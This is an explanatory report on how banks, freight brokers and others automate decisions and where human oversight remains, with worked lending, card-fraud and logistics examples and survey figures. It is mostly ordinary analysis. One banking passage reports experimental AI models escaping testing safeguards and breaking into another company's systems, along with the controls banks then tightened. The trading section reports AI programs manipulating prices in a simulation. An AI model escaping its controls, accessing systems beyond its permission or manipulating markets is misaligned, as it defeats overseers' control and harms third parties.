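# Automated decisions in banking, logistics and customer service, and the human oversight that remains

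## What counts as an automated decision, and what counts as overseeing one?

Banks, freight and warehouse operators, and customer service departments use software for decisions that employees once made case by case, such as whether to lend to an applicant, which lorry takes a pallet, or whether a customer gets a refund. Some of this software only advises an employee, while some acts on its own and the employee finds out afterwards or not at all. "Automation" covers both. "Oversight" can likewise mean approving each loan before the money moves or skimming a few of last month's loans.

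In this report, an *automated decision* is one that software makes and carries out without a person approving that case, and that affects a person, a payment or a shipment. The approval must be for the individual case, so a manager who signed off a lending system in January has not approved the refusal it sends out in June. A program that predicts a late delivery makes an automated decision if it rebooks the delivery, but not if it only puts a warning on a planner's screen. Software that recommends while a person decides is *decision support*.

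### Fixed rules, scoring models and agents

Automated decisions are much older than the current wave of AI, and the simplest need only a written rule. A cash machine keeps a card after three wrong PINs. A stock system reorders packing tape when the count drops below 200 rolls, and a phone menu sends everyone who presses 2 to the billing team. Such a rule always gives the same result for the same input, and anyone who can read it can explain the result.

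A statistical scoring model uses past cases to make estimates about new ones. Lenders use one to estimate the probability that an applicant will fail to repay; a haulier can use one to predict which deliveries will run late, and a call centre to predict which callers are about to cancel. An estimate leads to a decision only once somebody attaches a cut-off to it. Suppose a bank earns £800 on a £10,000 loan that the borrower repays and loses £6,000 on one that the borrower does not. If the probability of default is *p*, the expected profit is 800(1 − *p*) − 6,000*p*, which falls to zero at *p* = 800/6,800, or about 11.8 per cent. The bank might then refuse everyone above 12 per cent, accept everyone below 5 per cent, and send the band in between to an employee. That last step is an *escalation*, in which the system passes a case to a person because a rule or a confidence threshold requires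 it. People chose the two cut-offs, which are fixed rules applied to probabilities estimated from data.

An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model (the technology behind ChatGPT) that plans steps and uses tools to carry out a task. Some agents have more freedom to act than others. Given a complaint about a broken kettle, a customer service agent might look up the order, check the returns policy and issue the refund. A freight agent might email several hauliers for quotes and book one of them. In banking, PKO Bank Polski announced an agent in August 2026 that reads customers' messages, sorts them by subject and proposes what to do next, according to Infor.pl's *Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce*, a Polish report on agents in banks. Proposing a next step is decision support, but the sorting is arguably already an automated decision if it determines which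 queue a complaint joins and how long the customer waits.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) is a study of AI in consumer finance that the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, asked Mills to conduct. He complains that companies now attach the label "agent" to old rules-based workflows with little autonomy. He reserves it for systems that work out their own approach to a task, pick their own tools and judge when to ask a person for help. That last ability matters for oversight because an agent may partly decide which cases reach an employee, whereas people decided in advance which applications the scoring model above would refer to one.

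### In the loop and on the loop

A *human in the loop* must approve each case before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* watches the system run and can step in, but does not approve each case. By definition, a decision with a human in the loop is never automated, however much of the work the software did. Mills's glossary includes the human in the loop but not the human on the loop, which is odd because he expects people in financial firms to move towards monitoring.

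Lloyds Banking Group uses software agents for decision support. They analyse suspected debit card fraud and recommend an outcome, and the bank's specialists make the final decision. Infor.pl reports the bank's own figures for a 90-day period: the system supported staff on more than 10,600 cases, its recommendations were over 90 per cent accurate, and the number of cases in which staff changed the recommendation fell by 30 per cent.

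That last number is hard to interpret. Staff may have changed fewer recommendations because the recommendations got better, or because they checked them less carefully. Experimenters have studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, at length, but a falling count of changes is not enough to distinguish it from improvement. The same ambiguity affects any count of *overrides*, cases in which a person changes or stops what the system decided. An approver who clicks "yes" on everything is formally part of the process, but the outcomes are the same as if there were no approver.

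### Five roles, and one loan

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are broad categories, so researchers have built more detailed scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea work. Mills takes his scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intended it to operate without user involvement. The scale names each level after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

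A self-employed plumber asks a bank for £10,000 to buy a van. The scale includes the underwriter, the bank employee who judges applications, but not the plumber, who has the most at stake.

If the underwriter is the *operator*, the software helps when she asks. She reads the file, has the software summarise twelve months of bank statements, and notices that income drops every January. She decides what to look at next and whether to approve the loan.

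As a *collaborator*, she shares the work with the software. The software drafts a plan for the assessment and she edits it. The software checks the declared income against the statements while she phones the plumber about January. Each has access to the other's work, and she can take over any of the software's tasks.

As a *consultant*, she lets the software lead the assessment and send her questions, such as whether to treat the January dip as seasonal. In the version Feng and colleagues describe, she can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but she may be unable to edit the result or take over the work.

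As *approver*, she sees a finished proposal: £10,000 over four years at a stated rate, ready to send. She accepts or rejects it.

As an *observer*, she sees a line in a log after the software has assessed the plumber, decided whether to make him an offer and, if he accepted one, paid out the money.

Two of these labels are used in conflicting ways that change who decides, and "consultant" is the more confusing of the two. In his summary and in his table of tasks inside firms, Mills has the AI recommend while the human decides, which would make the plumber's loan a case of decision support. In his diagram of the scale, the AI leads and the human gives guidance, so the underwriter might answer a question about January without ever ruling on the loan. Another well-known scale, by Morris and colleagues, uses "consultant" for the AI instead of the human, as the tables in *Defining AI Agents* (2026),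 a compendium of such definitions, show. Anyone who reads that a bank keeps its staff on as "consultants" would still need to find out who can refuse the loan.

The meaning of "observer" also varies. Mills's observer is a human on the loop, who can intervene when the system moves outside agreed limits, for instance if refusals suddenly double. Feng and colleagues give the observer only an emergency switch that shuts off all the agent's activity. That barely qualifies as being on the loop, since the underwriter could not save the plumber's application without stopping everyone else's.

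An underwriter who signs off every loan is both an approver and a human in the loop. But in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the agent refers to the approver only when it hits an obstacle or reaches an action that requires consent. If the bank requires consent only above £25,000, nobody approves the plumber's £10,000 loan. That loan is an automated decision, even though the bank could truthfully say its system has human approval.

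Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the system's capability. The software could be identical in all five versions, and even a very capable agent can be required to check with its user before every step. Morris and colleagues tie the two more closely and expect autonomy to increase as capability grows. For a bank deciding where to require a human signature, the design view seems right, though autonomy in this sense is harder to measure than to describe. Feng and colleagues sketch a test in which an agent starts a task with no user help and then gets more help until it reaches a set pass mark. An agent that passes alone gets the top autonomy level. This measures how much help the agent needs, so it would assign the wrong level to an agent that could manage alone but is designed to ask anyway.

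Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation, using a loan as his example. If a bank already assesses applications automatically and then adds AI to the process, the human's job does not change, so adding AI has limited effect on autonomy in his sense. A bank can therefore report little movement along the scale even when software decides nearly all of its loans, because software was already deciding them.

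### Where a person can stand

Each of the five roles describes one person's relation to one system. An organisation can also put people at different points in the same stream of decisions, and each sees different cases.

| Where the person stands | Cases the person sees | What tends to get past |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | None individually, though the choice affects all of them | Situations nobody foresaw |
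| Approving cases | Every case, before it takes effect | Errors the approver accepts without checking |
| Handling escalations | Cases the system flags | Errors the system made with confidence |
| Sampling finished cases | A selection, after the effect | Rare errors, and harm already done |
| Hearing appeals | Cases that somebody contests | Errors that nobody notices or minds |

Suppose the plumber's January dip leads the scoring model to put his chance of default at 13 per cent when 4 per cent would be fair. The people who set the cut-offs don't see individual cases like his, and the escalation desk doesn't see him either, because 13 per cent falls outside the uncertain band and the system refuses him automatically. A colleague who samples finished cases might find the error next month. Otherwise, it will be caught only if he complains to the appeals desk. If the error runs the other way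 and the bank lends to someone who cannot repay, no one complains at first. The same is true of a refund that a customer service agent should not have paid, or a pallet that took an expensive route and still arrived on time.

Some firms expect people to move towards the top row of the table. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants in its late 2025 discussions with banks and insurers thought agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found something similar in business tools. Once deployed, six of the 30 often run in response to an event such as a new email, with no person involved during the task. On some business platforms, people can intervene only by stopping every agent or withdrawing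 the deployment, so they cannot override a single case.

Mills wants firms to go beyond naming a place and to specify what the person there is supposed to do, what information they get, when they can intervene and how their objections are recorded. The FCA has since asked for much the same. In its October 2026 examples of good practice, which National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises, it calls for oversight that is more than box-ticking. It also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before working out who could challenge the results.

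### How much is automated? It depends what you count

A hypothetical bank has 100 systems, two of which act alone. One clears or blocks 10 million card payments a day and the other grants or refuses 100,000 small overdrafts a day, for a daily total of 10.1 million decisions. The other 98 systems each advise staff on 1,000 decisions a day, or 98,000 in all.

The bank is 2 per cent automated if we count systems, and 99 per cent automated if we count decisions (10,100,000 out of 10,198,000). Both figures are correct, so the bank could report either.

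Measuring the automated share by value gives a third answer. If automated decisions involve £30 on average and those made by staff involve £20,000, software alone decides on about £303 million a day and people decide on £1.96 billion, so the automated share is 13 per cent.

The number of decisions depends on what counts as one. Under the definition above, letting an ordinary card payment through is a decision, because the software could have blocked it. If only blocked payments counted, and one in a thousand were blocked, there would be 10,000 of them plus the 100,000 overdrafts, and the automated share would drop from 99 per cent to 53.

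Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) relates that when the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed UK financial firms in 2026, 2 per cent of those that answered in full reported agents with broad autonomy. This is a share of firms, so it doesn't show how many decisions those agents made.

Measures of oversight have the same weakness. *Review coverage* is the share of automated decisions that a person looks at, before or after they take effect. The *supervision ratio* is the number of agents, machines or decisions for which one person is responsible. If the imaginary bank has five employees overseeing its two automated systems, it seems well staffed, with 2.5 employees per system, but each employee is responsible for 2.02 million decisions a day. If each reads 200 cases a day, review coverage is about one case in 10,000.

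*Manual fallback*, the ability of staff to do the work themselves when the system fails, also depends on volume. At two minutes a case, four or five people could handle a day's cases from one of the 98 advisory systems. Doing the work of the two automated systems would take about 42,000 people.

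## How much of banking is decided by machines?

Software alone approves or declines almost every card payment and many applications for small personal loans. It also selects which transactions a money-laundering investigator reads, but the investigator decides what to do about them. Many banks still process standing orders partly by hand. An average across these functions would not be very useful, so it is better to consider each one separately.

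| Function | What software usually decides | Typical speed | Cases that reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Whether to approve or block | A second or two | Disputes, and blocks the customer cannot clear alone |
| Personal loans | Whether to accept, refuse or refer, and often the interest rate | Minutes | Borderline scores, and details that do not match |
| Identity checks | Whether a new customer passes | Minutes | Unclear documents and possible matches with sanctions lists |
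| Money-laundering monitoring | Which activity to flag | Often overnight | Flagged activity |
| Trading | The timing, size and price of each order | Milliseconds upwards | The investment decision itself, and breached limits |
| Back office | Whether a routine entry goes through | Daily runs | Entries that fail or do not match |

### One card payment

A plumber buys a £340 drill at a builders' merchant. He puts his card in the terminal and types his PIN. The card's chip produces a one-off code showing that the card is genuine, and the terminal sends this code, the amount and the shop's details to the shop's bank. The shop's bank forwards them to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which passes them to the plumber's bank.

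His bank's software first applies fixed rules, which require an active card, a valid code and £340 in the account. A scoring model then estimates the probability that somebody other than the plumber is using the card, perhaps from the amount, the type of shop, and the distance and time since his last purchase. The software compares this estimate with a cut-off and approves or declines the payment. For an online purchase, it can also ask the customer to confirm in the bank's app. The whole exchange usually takes a second or two, so nobody at the bank could review the payment before the shop needs an answer. If the bank's system is down, the card network can make the decision under rules the bank agreed in advance.

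The cut-off for declining a payment can be low. Suppose the bank loses the full £340 if it approves a fraud, and loses £5 in fees and goodwill if it declines an honest customer. At a fraud probability of *p*, approving costs 340*p* on average and declining costs 5(1 − *p*). Declining becomes cheaper once *p* passes 5/345, or about 1.4 per cent, so the bank would decline a payment that is 98 per cent likely to be genuine. For a £20 payment, the same calculation gives a cut-off of 20 per cent.

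Even a blocked payment may never reach an employee. The bank can text the plumber to ask whether the purchase was his, and if he replies "yes" the software unblocks the card. An employee gets involved if the plumber calls, or if he later disputes a payment that went through. The Lloyds agents that advise specialists on suspected debit card fraud handled about 118 cases a day over the 90 days the bank reported on. That is a tiny fraction of the card payments a bank of that size processes, so the agents presumably handle the cases left after the automatic decisions.

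### One loan application

At eleven at night, a nurse uses her phone to apply for a £6,000 loan to replace her kitchen. The bank's software checks her identity and whether she meets its basic rules, such as being an adult, living in the UK and not being bankrupt. It requests her file from a credit reference agency, a company that collects records of people's borrowing. A scoring model then uses the file and her answers to estimate how likely she is to default.

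The software then checks whether she can afford the loan. She takes home £2,300 a month and has £400 left after rent, bills and existing debts. Borrowing £6,000 over three years at 9 per cent costs about £191 a month, which would leave her £209. If the bank requires borrowers to have at least £150 left over, she passes. The software sets her interest rate, sends her an agreement to sign and pays out the money, perhaps ten minutes after she started and without any employee looking at her application.

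But £250 of her monthly income is overtime. If the bank ignores overtime, she has only £150 left before the loan repayment and would be £41 short after it, so the software refuses her. In effect, whoever wrote the overtime rule decided her case, possibly years earlier. Data protection law gives her some rights to contest the refusal, but she may not know that overtime was the reason.

Her application would go to an underwriter if the software could not settle it, perhaps because her payslip did not match the money arriving in her account, her address differed from the one in her credit file, or her score fell in the band that the bank refers to staff. The decision could then take a day or more. Staff also tend to have a bigger role in large or unusual loans, since a mortgage involves a property and a business loan involves accounts that somebody has to interpret. Banks now use AI to speed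 up underwriting for commercial loans, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Hiring Dilemma*, but underwriters can still decide every case when the work is faster.

The share of loans decided without a person depends on whether the lender counts people who never apply. Many lenders tell people how likely they are to be accepted before they formally apply. Suppose 1,000 people check, and 400 give up because the software rates their chances as low. Of the 600 who apply, the software accepts 300, refuses 180 and refers 120 to staff, so it decides 80 per cent of applications. If we include the people who gave up, it has determined the outcome for 88 per cent of those who wanted a loan.

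### Identity checks and money laundering

Opening an account on a phone often involves photographing a passport and taking a selfie. Software checks the passport for signs of forgery, compares the two faces and looks for the applicant's name on lists of people under sanctions. If the software finds no problems, the account can open within minutes. If the photograph is blurred or the name resembles one on a list, an employee reviews the application.

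Once the customer starts using the account, monitoring software checks the transactions for suspicious patterns, often in overnight batches. One pattern is a run of cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which American banks have to report them. The software raises an alert, and an analyst either closes it or passes it to an investigator. In a UK bank, a designated officer then decides whether to report the customer to the National Crime Agency. So the software here mostly selects cases for people to decide.

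Most of the alerts that analysts read concern innocent customers, because launderers are rare. Suppose a bank has a million customers, 200 of whom launder money. Its software flags 90 per cent of the launderers and 1 per cent of everyone else. It raises 180 correct alerts and 9,998 false ones, so fewer than two alerts in 100 are correct. At 20 minutes each, reading them all takes about 3,400 hours, or a month's work for 21 full-time employees.

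A bank in this position has an obvious reason to let a second model close the least suspicious alerts. If that model closes 6,000 of them, analysts have only 4,178 left to read, and the bank has automated 6,000 human decisions without any customer noticing. Analysts don't see the 20 launderers the software never flagged, with or without the second model.

Some banks want agents to do more of this work. DBS, OCBC and UOB in Singapore are redesigning customer onboarding, identity checks and compliance around them, according to The Business Times' *The rise of the 'digital colleague'?*. But Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, which sells compliance software, told the newspaper that many banks are still running pilots in controlled environments. He thinks it is harder to use AI in regulated work where its output changes a customer's risk rating. If an agent on its own lowers a company's risk rating,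 that affects how closely the bank will watch the company.

### Trading

A pension fund manager decides to buy 500,000 shares in a supermarket chain. A single order of that size would push up the price, so she gives the purchase to an execution algorithm, which splits it into 2,000 orders of 250 shares and decides when, where and at what price to place each one.

Professional investors' tools can execute trades in milliseconds, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. Nobody can approve orders at that speed, so people stay on the loop by setting limits beforehand, such as the total amount the program can buy, and stopping it if something looks wrong. Market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, automate more than the pension fund does because their software can choose every trade, with no original order from a person.

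It is therefore odd that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater reportedly don't allow AI to decide trades (凤凰网, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026, a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report). "AI" here probably means newer systems such as agents, not the algorithms that have traded for decades. If so, these firms won't let an agent decide to buy the supermarket shares, but software can still place the 2,000 small orders.

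Having a person approve each order would not catch every problem. 凤凰网 also describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs reacted to one another's trades and could end up manipulating prices without communicating. Each order might look ordinary to the person approving it.

Some amateur investors are less cautious than the banks. Moomoo, a trading platform, introduced trading by agents in April 2026. Its US chief executive, who has an interest in promoting the product, estimates that agents could execute about 20 per cent of the platform's trading volume by the end of the year. Hindustan Times also describes a 19-year-old investor who chose a strategy and lets an agent choose the trades. The agent looks for large options trades, scores them, checks the best one against a list of criteria and then buys.

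### The back office

Many UK banks have not fully automated even simple tasks such as adding daily interest. A savings account with £5,000 in it at 4 per cent earns about 55p a day, and working this out takes one multiplication, one division and no judgement. The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* reports a March 2026 survey of 150 people who lead innovation at UK banks. Between 10 and 13 per cent said their banks fully automated tasks such as adding daily interest, paying standing orders and making scheduled changes to interest rates. Between 37 and 42 per cent said their banks still relied heavily on manual work and on handling exceptions. An exception might be a standing order to a closed account, where somebody has to find out what to do with the money.

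SaaScada, which published the survey, sells core banking software and so has a commercial interest in finding that banks need it. It also surveyed only banks with balance sheets between £0.5 billion and £100 billion, which leaves out the largest high street banks. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat doubtful. But respondents gave a plausible explanation, with 77 per cent saying that old systems that restrict access to data significantly limited their ability to adopt AI. Only 31 per cent were actively using any AI in core operations or decision-making. A bank can therefore approve card payments in a second while its staff still correct interest entries by hand.

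### What the Bank of England counted

The best-known figures on automation in UK finance come from joint surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA, which count systems and firms rather than decisions.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms said that 55 per cent of their AI use cases (individual applications of AI, such as scoring loan applicants) involved some degree of automated decision-making and that 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Of these firms, 50 were UK banks and 18 were international banks. The others included insurers, fund managers and payment companies.

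A "semi-autonomous" category falls between these two figures, covering systems that make a range of decisions alone but involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. After giving the 55 per cent figure, the Bank describes "24% of those" as semi-autonomous. Read literally, this means 24 per cent of the 55 per cent, or about 13 per cent of all use cases. That is probably the reading to use, but the Bank may have meant 24 per cent of all use cases, since it reports fully autonomous systems that way. It also labels the chart as a percentage of firms, which fits neither reading.

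Only the semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems clearly decide some cases without a person's approval. Together they make up about 15 per cent of use cases on the literal reading, or 26 per cent on the other. The rest of the 55 per cent may include software that only advises.

The next survey came out on 26 October 2026. It had 196 respondents, and 86 per cent of them used AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024. As Legal 500 warns, the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed, so part of the rise may come from who answered. Only 105 firms completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80 per cent had deployed agents and another 14 per cent planned to within a year. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown:

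| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a firm can have several kinds of agent. The 46 per cent seems more important than the 2 per cent, which press coverage focused on. Agents that act within fixed rules, or that need approval only for certain actions, can make automated decisions. Nearly half of these firms may therefore have agents that do so, though perhaps only for minor decisions such as which team should get an email.

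No more than 9 per cent of firms used agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Automated messages to customers were more popular, at 16 per cent of firms, or 34 per cent including plans. Although 94 per cent had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. Firms without such monitoring are poorly placed to put people on the loop, because people can't step in when they don't know that something has gone wrong.

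The two surveys cannot show whether full autonomy has changed, because their 2 per cent figures measure different things. The 2024 figure is a share of use cases, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms, or about two of the 105. Suppose 100 firms have ten AI systems each, and 20 of these 1,000 systems are fully autonomous. Those 20 systems could belong to as few as two firms or as many as 20, so 2 per cent of systems could mean anywhere between 2 and 20 per cent of firms. The 2026 figure also covers only agents, so it excludes a scoring model that blocks cards with no person involved.

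The size of the firms matters too. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43 per cent of all reported systems and 62 per cent of the highly material ones, meaning those with the greatest impact, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The two firms with broadly autonomous agents could affect millions of customers if they belong to this group, but very few if they are small brokers.

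### The Cambridge survey

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* covers 628 organisations operating in 151 jurisdictions: 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI, and 130 central banks and other regulators. Of the financial firms, 203 are fintechs (newer, technology-based companies) and 149 are traditional institutions.

Of the financial firms, 52 per cent were adopting agents, with 29 per cent still piloting them and 23 per cent further along. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57 per cent) than traditional institutions (45 per cent), so a sample with fewer fintechs would have produced a lower total.

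Process automation was the most common use of AI in the survey, with 79 per cent of firms at least piloting it, compared with 57 per cent for fraud detection and 54 per cent for credit risk modelling. These are shares of firms rather than decisions, so a bank testing a credit model on last year's applications counts the same as one that already uses its model to reject applicants. The UK figures, by contrast, may understate automation. Every card issuer needs software to detect fraud, but only 33 per cent of firms in the 2024 Bank of England survey used AI for it. Many of those firms issue no cards, and some may not have counted fixed rules as AI.

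Another Cambridge result casts doubt on the claims of progress. Fifty-three per cent of the financial firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet reported high maturity in generative AI and agents. That budget can cover a good deal of subscription software, but it would hardly be enough to rebuild a lending business around agents. Fifty-five per cent of the financial firms also named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk.

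### What banks say their agents do

In *An agentic bank?*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise taking claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", since there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on investment. The Cambridge survey supports the second point, as more than half of its financial firms, and 76 per cent of large institutions, found the value of AI hard to measure.

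The lack of a definition of "agent" also makes adoption figures hard to compare. In December 2025, Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) cited a prediction by Gartner, a research firm, that 40 per cent of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. Cambridge reported 52 per cent by April, including pilots, and the Bank of England 80 per cent by October. Agents may have spread faster than Gartner expected, but the surveys questioned different firms, which surely had different ideas of what an agent is.

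Several of the systems banks talk about leave the decision with a person. Investment bankers at JPMorgan and Citi use Felix, an agent from the start-up Rogo. Rogo's chief executive told Hindustan Times that Felix drafted a 24-page deal presentation within 25 minutes. A banker still has to decide whether a client should see it. Citi is also developing an agent with Google for its wealth clients, and says it will supplement human advisers rather than replace them.

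JPMorgan's Smart Cash seems to go further. The bank has begun a small pilot of the tool, which forecasts a user's cash flow and moves money to where it will earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). Smart Cash is decision support if the customer has to confirm each transfer, but it makes automated decisions if it moves money without the customer's approval. In that case, a wrong forecast could move £800 into savings and leave the customer short on the day the rent is due.

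JPMorgan is much stricter with other companies' agents. It blocks them from acting in retail customers' accounts, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has cited the danger of large numbers of rogue agents. The risk is real, but the bank also has a commercial reason for the block. An outside agent could move customers' savings to a competitor that pays more interest, whereas the bank decides where its own agent can send money.

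All major US banks use AI agents in parts of their business that include payments and transactions, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). What the agents do could vary widely. An agent used in payments might send the money, or it might explain to an employee why a payment failed.

Mills sees firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said banks' own risk departments are one thing slowing this down. This is partly because these departments traditionally check a model by working out how its inputs lead to its outputs, which they can do for a loan-scoring formula but not very well for an agent.

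In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. In response, several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened control of their own AI agents, unnamed sources told Reuters. The banks are limiting how long agents can keep working, separating them from critical systems and keeping passwords out of their reach. The next survey could still count these agents as "deployed", even though they have less freedom to act.

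One source added that banks need to record what each agent did and whether a person approved it. A bank with such records could calculate the share of actions that no person approved, which would measure automation better than the number of agents it owns.

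## How much of logistics is decided by machines?

Software reorders stock, prices freight, directs warehouse robots and, on a few American highways, drives trucks. People still handle many of the exceptions and do nearly all of the driving. The share of decisions that software makes alone is harder to establish than in banking, because many of the best-known figures come from companies describing their own systems. Some mistakes also take longer to discover than a wrongly blocked card, which the customer notices within seconds. Staff at a depot that orders too much bottled water may not notice for months.

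### Forecasting and reordering

A supermarket depot sends out an average of 100 cases of bottled water a day, and its supplier takes four days to deliver. Reordering software forecasts demand and then calculates a reorder point, the stock level at which the depot should order more:

reorder point = *dL* + *zσ*√*L*

Here *d* is the forecast daily demand (100 cases), *L* is the delivery time (4 days) and *σ* is the standard deviation of daily demand (say 20 cases). The safety factor *z* depends on how important it is to avoid running out. A value of 1.65 gives the depot about a 95 per cent chance of not running out before the delivery arrives, if demand follows a bell curve and each day is independent of the others. The reorder point is then 400 + 66 = 466 cases. This is an automated decision if the software places the order itself, although a person chose the 95 per cent target, and decision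 support if a planner has to confirm the order.

If a heatwave doubles demand just after the depot reorders, the 466 cases last a little over two days and the shops run out. The empty shelves are easy to see, but the shortage can also distort the next forecast. The tills record no sales of water, so software that learns only from sales could treat the shortage as a fall in demand. Ordering too much is obvious within a week for strawberries, but much less obvious for water.

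A planner who has seen a heatwave in the weather forecast can order more in advance. Her firm might also have the software refer unusual orders to her, such as any order twice the normal size. That rule would not help here, because software that has no data on the heatwave places an order of normal size.

A useful figure would be the share of orders that go through without a planner changing them. As with bank decisions, the share by number can be very different from the share by value. An unchanged order may also be one that the planner checked and approved or one that she never opened. A survey that asks managers to estimate the share is not reliable unless it specifies whether to measure by number or value and whether to include orders that were checked but left unchanged. Order records would be a better source than managers' estimates.

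### What a freight broker's agents decide

C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, finds carriers to move other companies' goods. It handles 37 million shipments a year and uses AI agents in most stages of the work. *How AI Is Transforming Logistics Operations* (Transport Topics, 2026) covers a talk in which the company's vice president for AI said its earlier AI stalled after automating 50 to 60 per cent of a process, whereas agents routinely automate more than 90 per cent.

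Suppose a furniture maker emails to ask the price of moving a truckload from Chicago to Dallas. An AI agent reads the email, gets a price from the company's pricing engine and emails back a quote. In McKinsey's *The Exchange*, an interview from January 2026, chief executive Dave Bozeman said that this takes 32 seconds, compared with 15 to 30 minutes before. He gave Fortune (2026) a slightly different figure for employees, up to 20 minutes, and said they got to only 60 per cent of requests, while the agent handles all of them.

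But software was already setting prices. Before generative AI, customers had to wait for an employee to pass along a figure from C.H. Robinson's Dynamic Pricing Engine, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson leveraging AI tools to answer email requests for quotes*. The AI agent mostly took over reading the emails and writing the replies. Customers get faster replies, but the time saved is a poor measure of how much judgement has moved from people to software.

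*LeanAI* (2026), a set of presentation slides from C.H. Robinson, shows the account team as the "human in the loop" for quotes. The team sets the pricing strategy, so people have real influence over prices, but it gives feedback to refine the system after the agent has sent the quote. A human in the loop would usually approve each quote before the customer received it.

Brokers can spot quotes that are too low more easily than quotes that are too high. If moving the furniture will cost $1,700 and the agent quotes $2,200, the customer will probably go elsewhere and the broker may never learn why. If the customer accepts a quote of $1,500, the broker loses $200. Suppose the agent makes both mistakes equally often, and customers accept 60 per cent of the quotes that are too low and 20 per cent of those that are too high. Three-quarters of the mispriced shipments the broker handles will then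 be underpriced, and staff who review only completed shipments will conclude that the agent prices too low.

Other agents handle the next steps. In June 2025, C.H. Robinson (2025) reported that one of them entered 5,500 emailed truckload orders a day into the company's system, taking about 90 seconds each. This saved 600 hours of labour a day, or about six and a half minutes per order. Yet an emailed order once took four hours to process, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Eden Prairie’s C.H. Robinson, a logistics stalwart, disrupting industry with AI* (2025). Both figures can be right if the order spent most of that time waiting for somebody to open it.

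Another agent set more than 3,000 appointments a day for pickups and deliveries. A third chose the freight class, which affects what a carrier charges, for 2,000 smaller shipments a day. People tend to notice mistakes in this work without looking for them, because a truck arrives at a warehouse that isn't expecting it or the carrier sends a corrected invoice.

International freight has been harder to automate. When C.H. Robinson announced agents for this work in October 2026, it disclosed that ten years of building online forms and data links had automated only about 5 per cent of its ocean and air booking requests. The agents have now sent more than 80,000 price quotes, and they make some choices that affect the journey. If a customer asks for a price from Shanghai, one agent works out which of the city's two ports the customer means. Another picks the centre where small consignments are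 combined in one container.

In customs work, agents sort documents and extract data while the company's customs brokers focus on validation and compliance. This has cut the time spent by 23 per cent, far less than for quotes, perhaps because people still do more of the difficult work. Competitors are also working on customs tools. S&P Global (2025) notes that the shipping line Maersk launched an AI customs tool in June 2025, and that the software company WiseTech was building agents for customs, tracking and accounting.

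### One missed pickup

A tile maker has three pallets ready for collection on Tuesday. They would not fill a truck, so he sends them "less than truckload" (LTL), which means one truck collects freight from as many as 20 shippers and takes it to a terminal for sorting. On Wednesday morning, C.H. Robinson's system has no confirmation that the carrier collected the tiles.

Until recently, an employee would have checked the carrier's website, phoned the carrier, recorded the answer and told the customer. If she could not find out what had happened, she would have had to retender the shipment, meaning offer it to carriers again. A second driver might then have arrived to find the tiles already gone, or still not ready.

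Now an AI agent phones the carrier and asks whether it picked up the shipment. If the carrier says yes and gives a time, such as 12:03, the system updates the tracking record. If the carrier gives a different answer, such as that the tiles were not ready, a second agent uses it to decide whether to reschedule the pickup, offer the shipment to carriers again or confirm that it is already moving, according to Container News. The company's slides also show that exceptions can go to employees, but they do not include the rule for deciding which cases do.

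Rescheduling changes what happens to a shipment, so it is an automated decision if the agent does it without approval. The two agents can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at once, according to a January press release from C.H. Robinson (2026). An employee could hardly approve each decision at that rate.

Suppose the person who answers the phone misreads the shipment number and tells the agent that the tiles left on Tuesday, when they are still at the tile maker's. The system then shows them as in transit, and because the answer was clear, the agent has no reason to escalate the case. The first person to notice may be the tile maker, who still has the three pallets. If the agent instead rebooks tiles that have already gone, the truck driver discovers the mistake on reaching the empty dock. An employee could make either mistake too.

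### What C.H. Robinson's numbers leave out

The company's figures mostly measure speed and volume. None of them is an error rate or an override rate.

| Company figure | What it measures | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Price quotes in 32 seconds | Speed of reply | How many quotes were badly wrong |
| 95% of checks on missed pickups automated | Share of checks | How often the agents misunderstood the carrier or chose the wrong next step |
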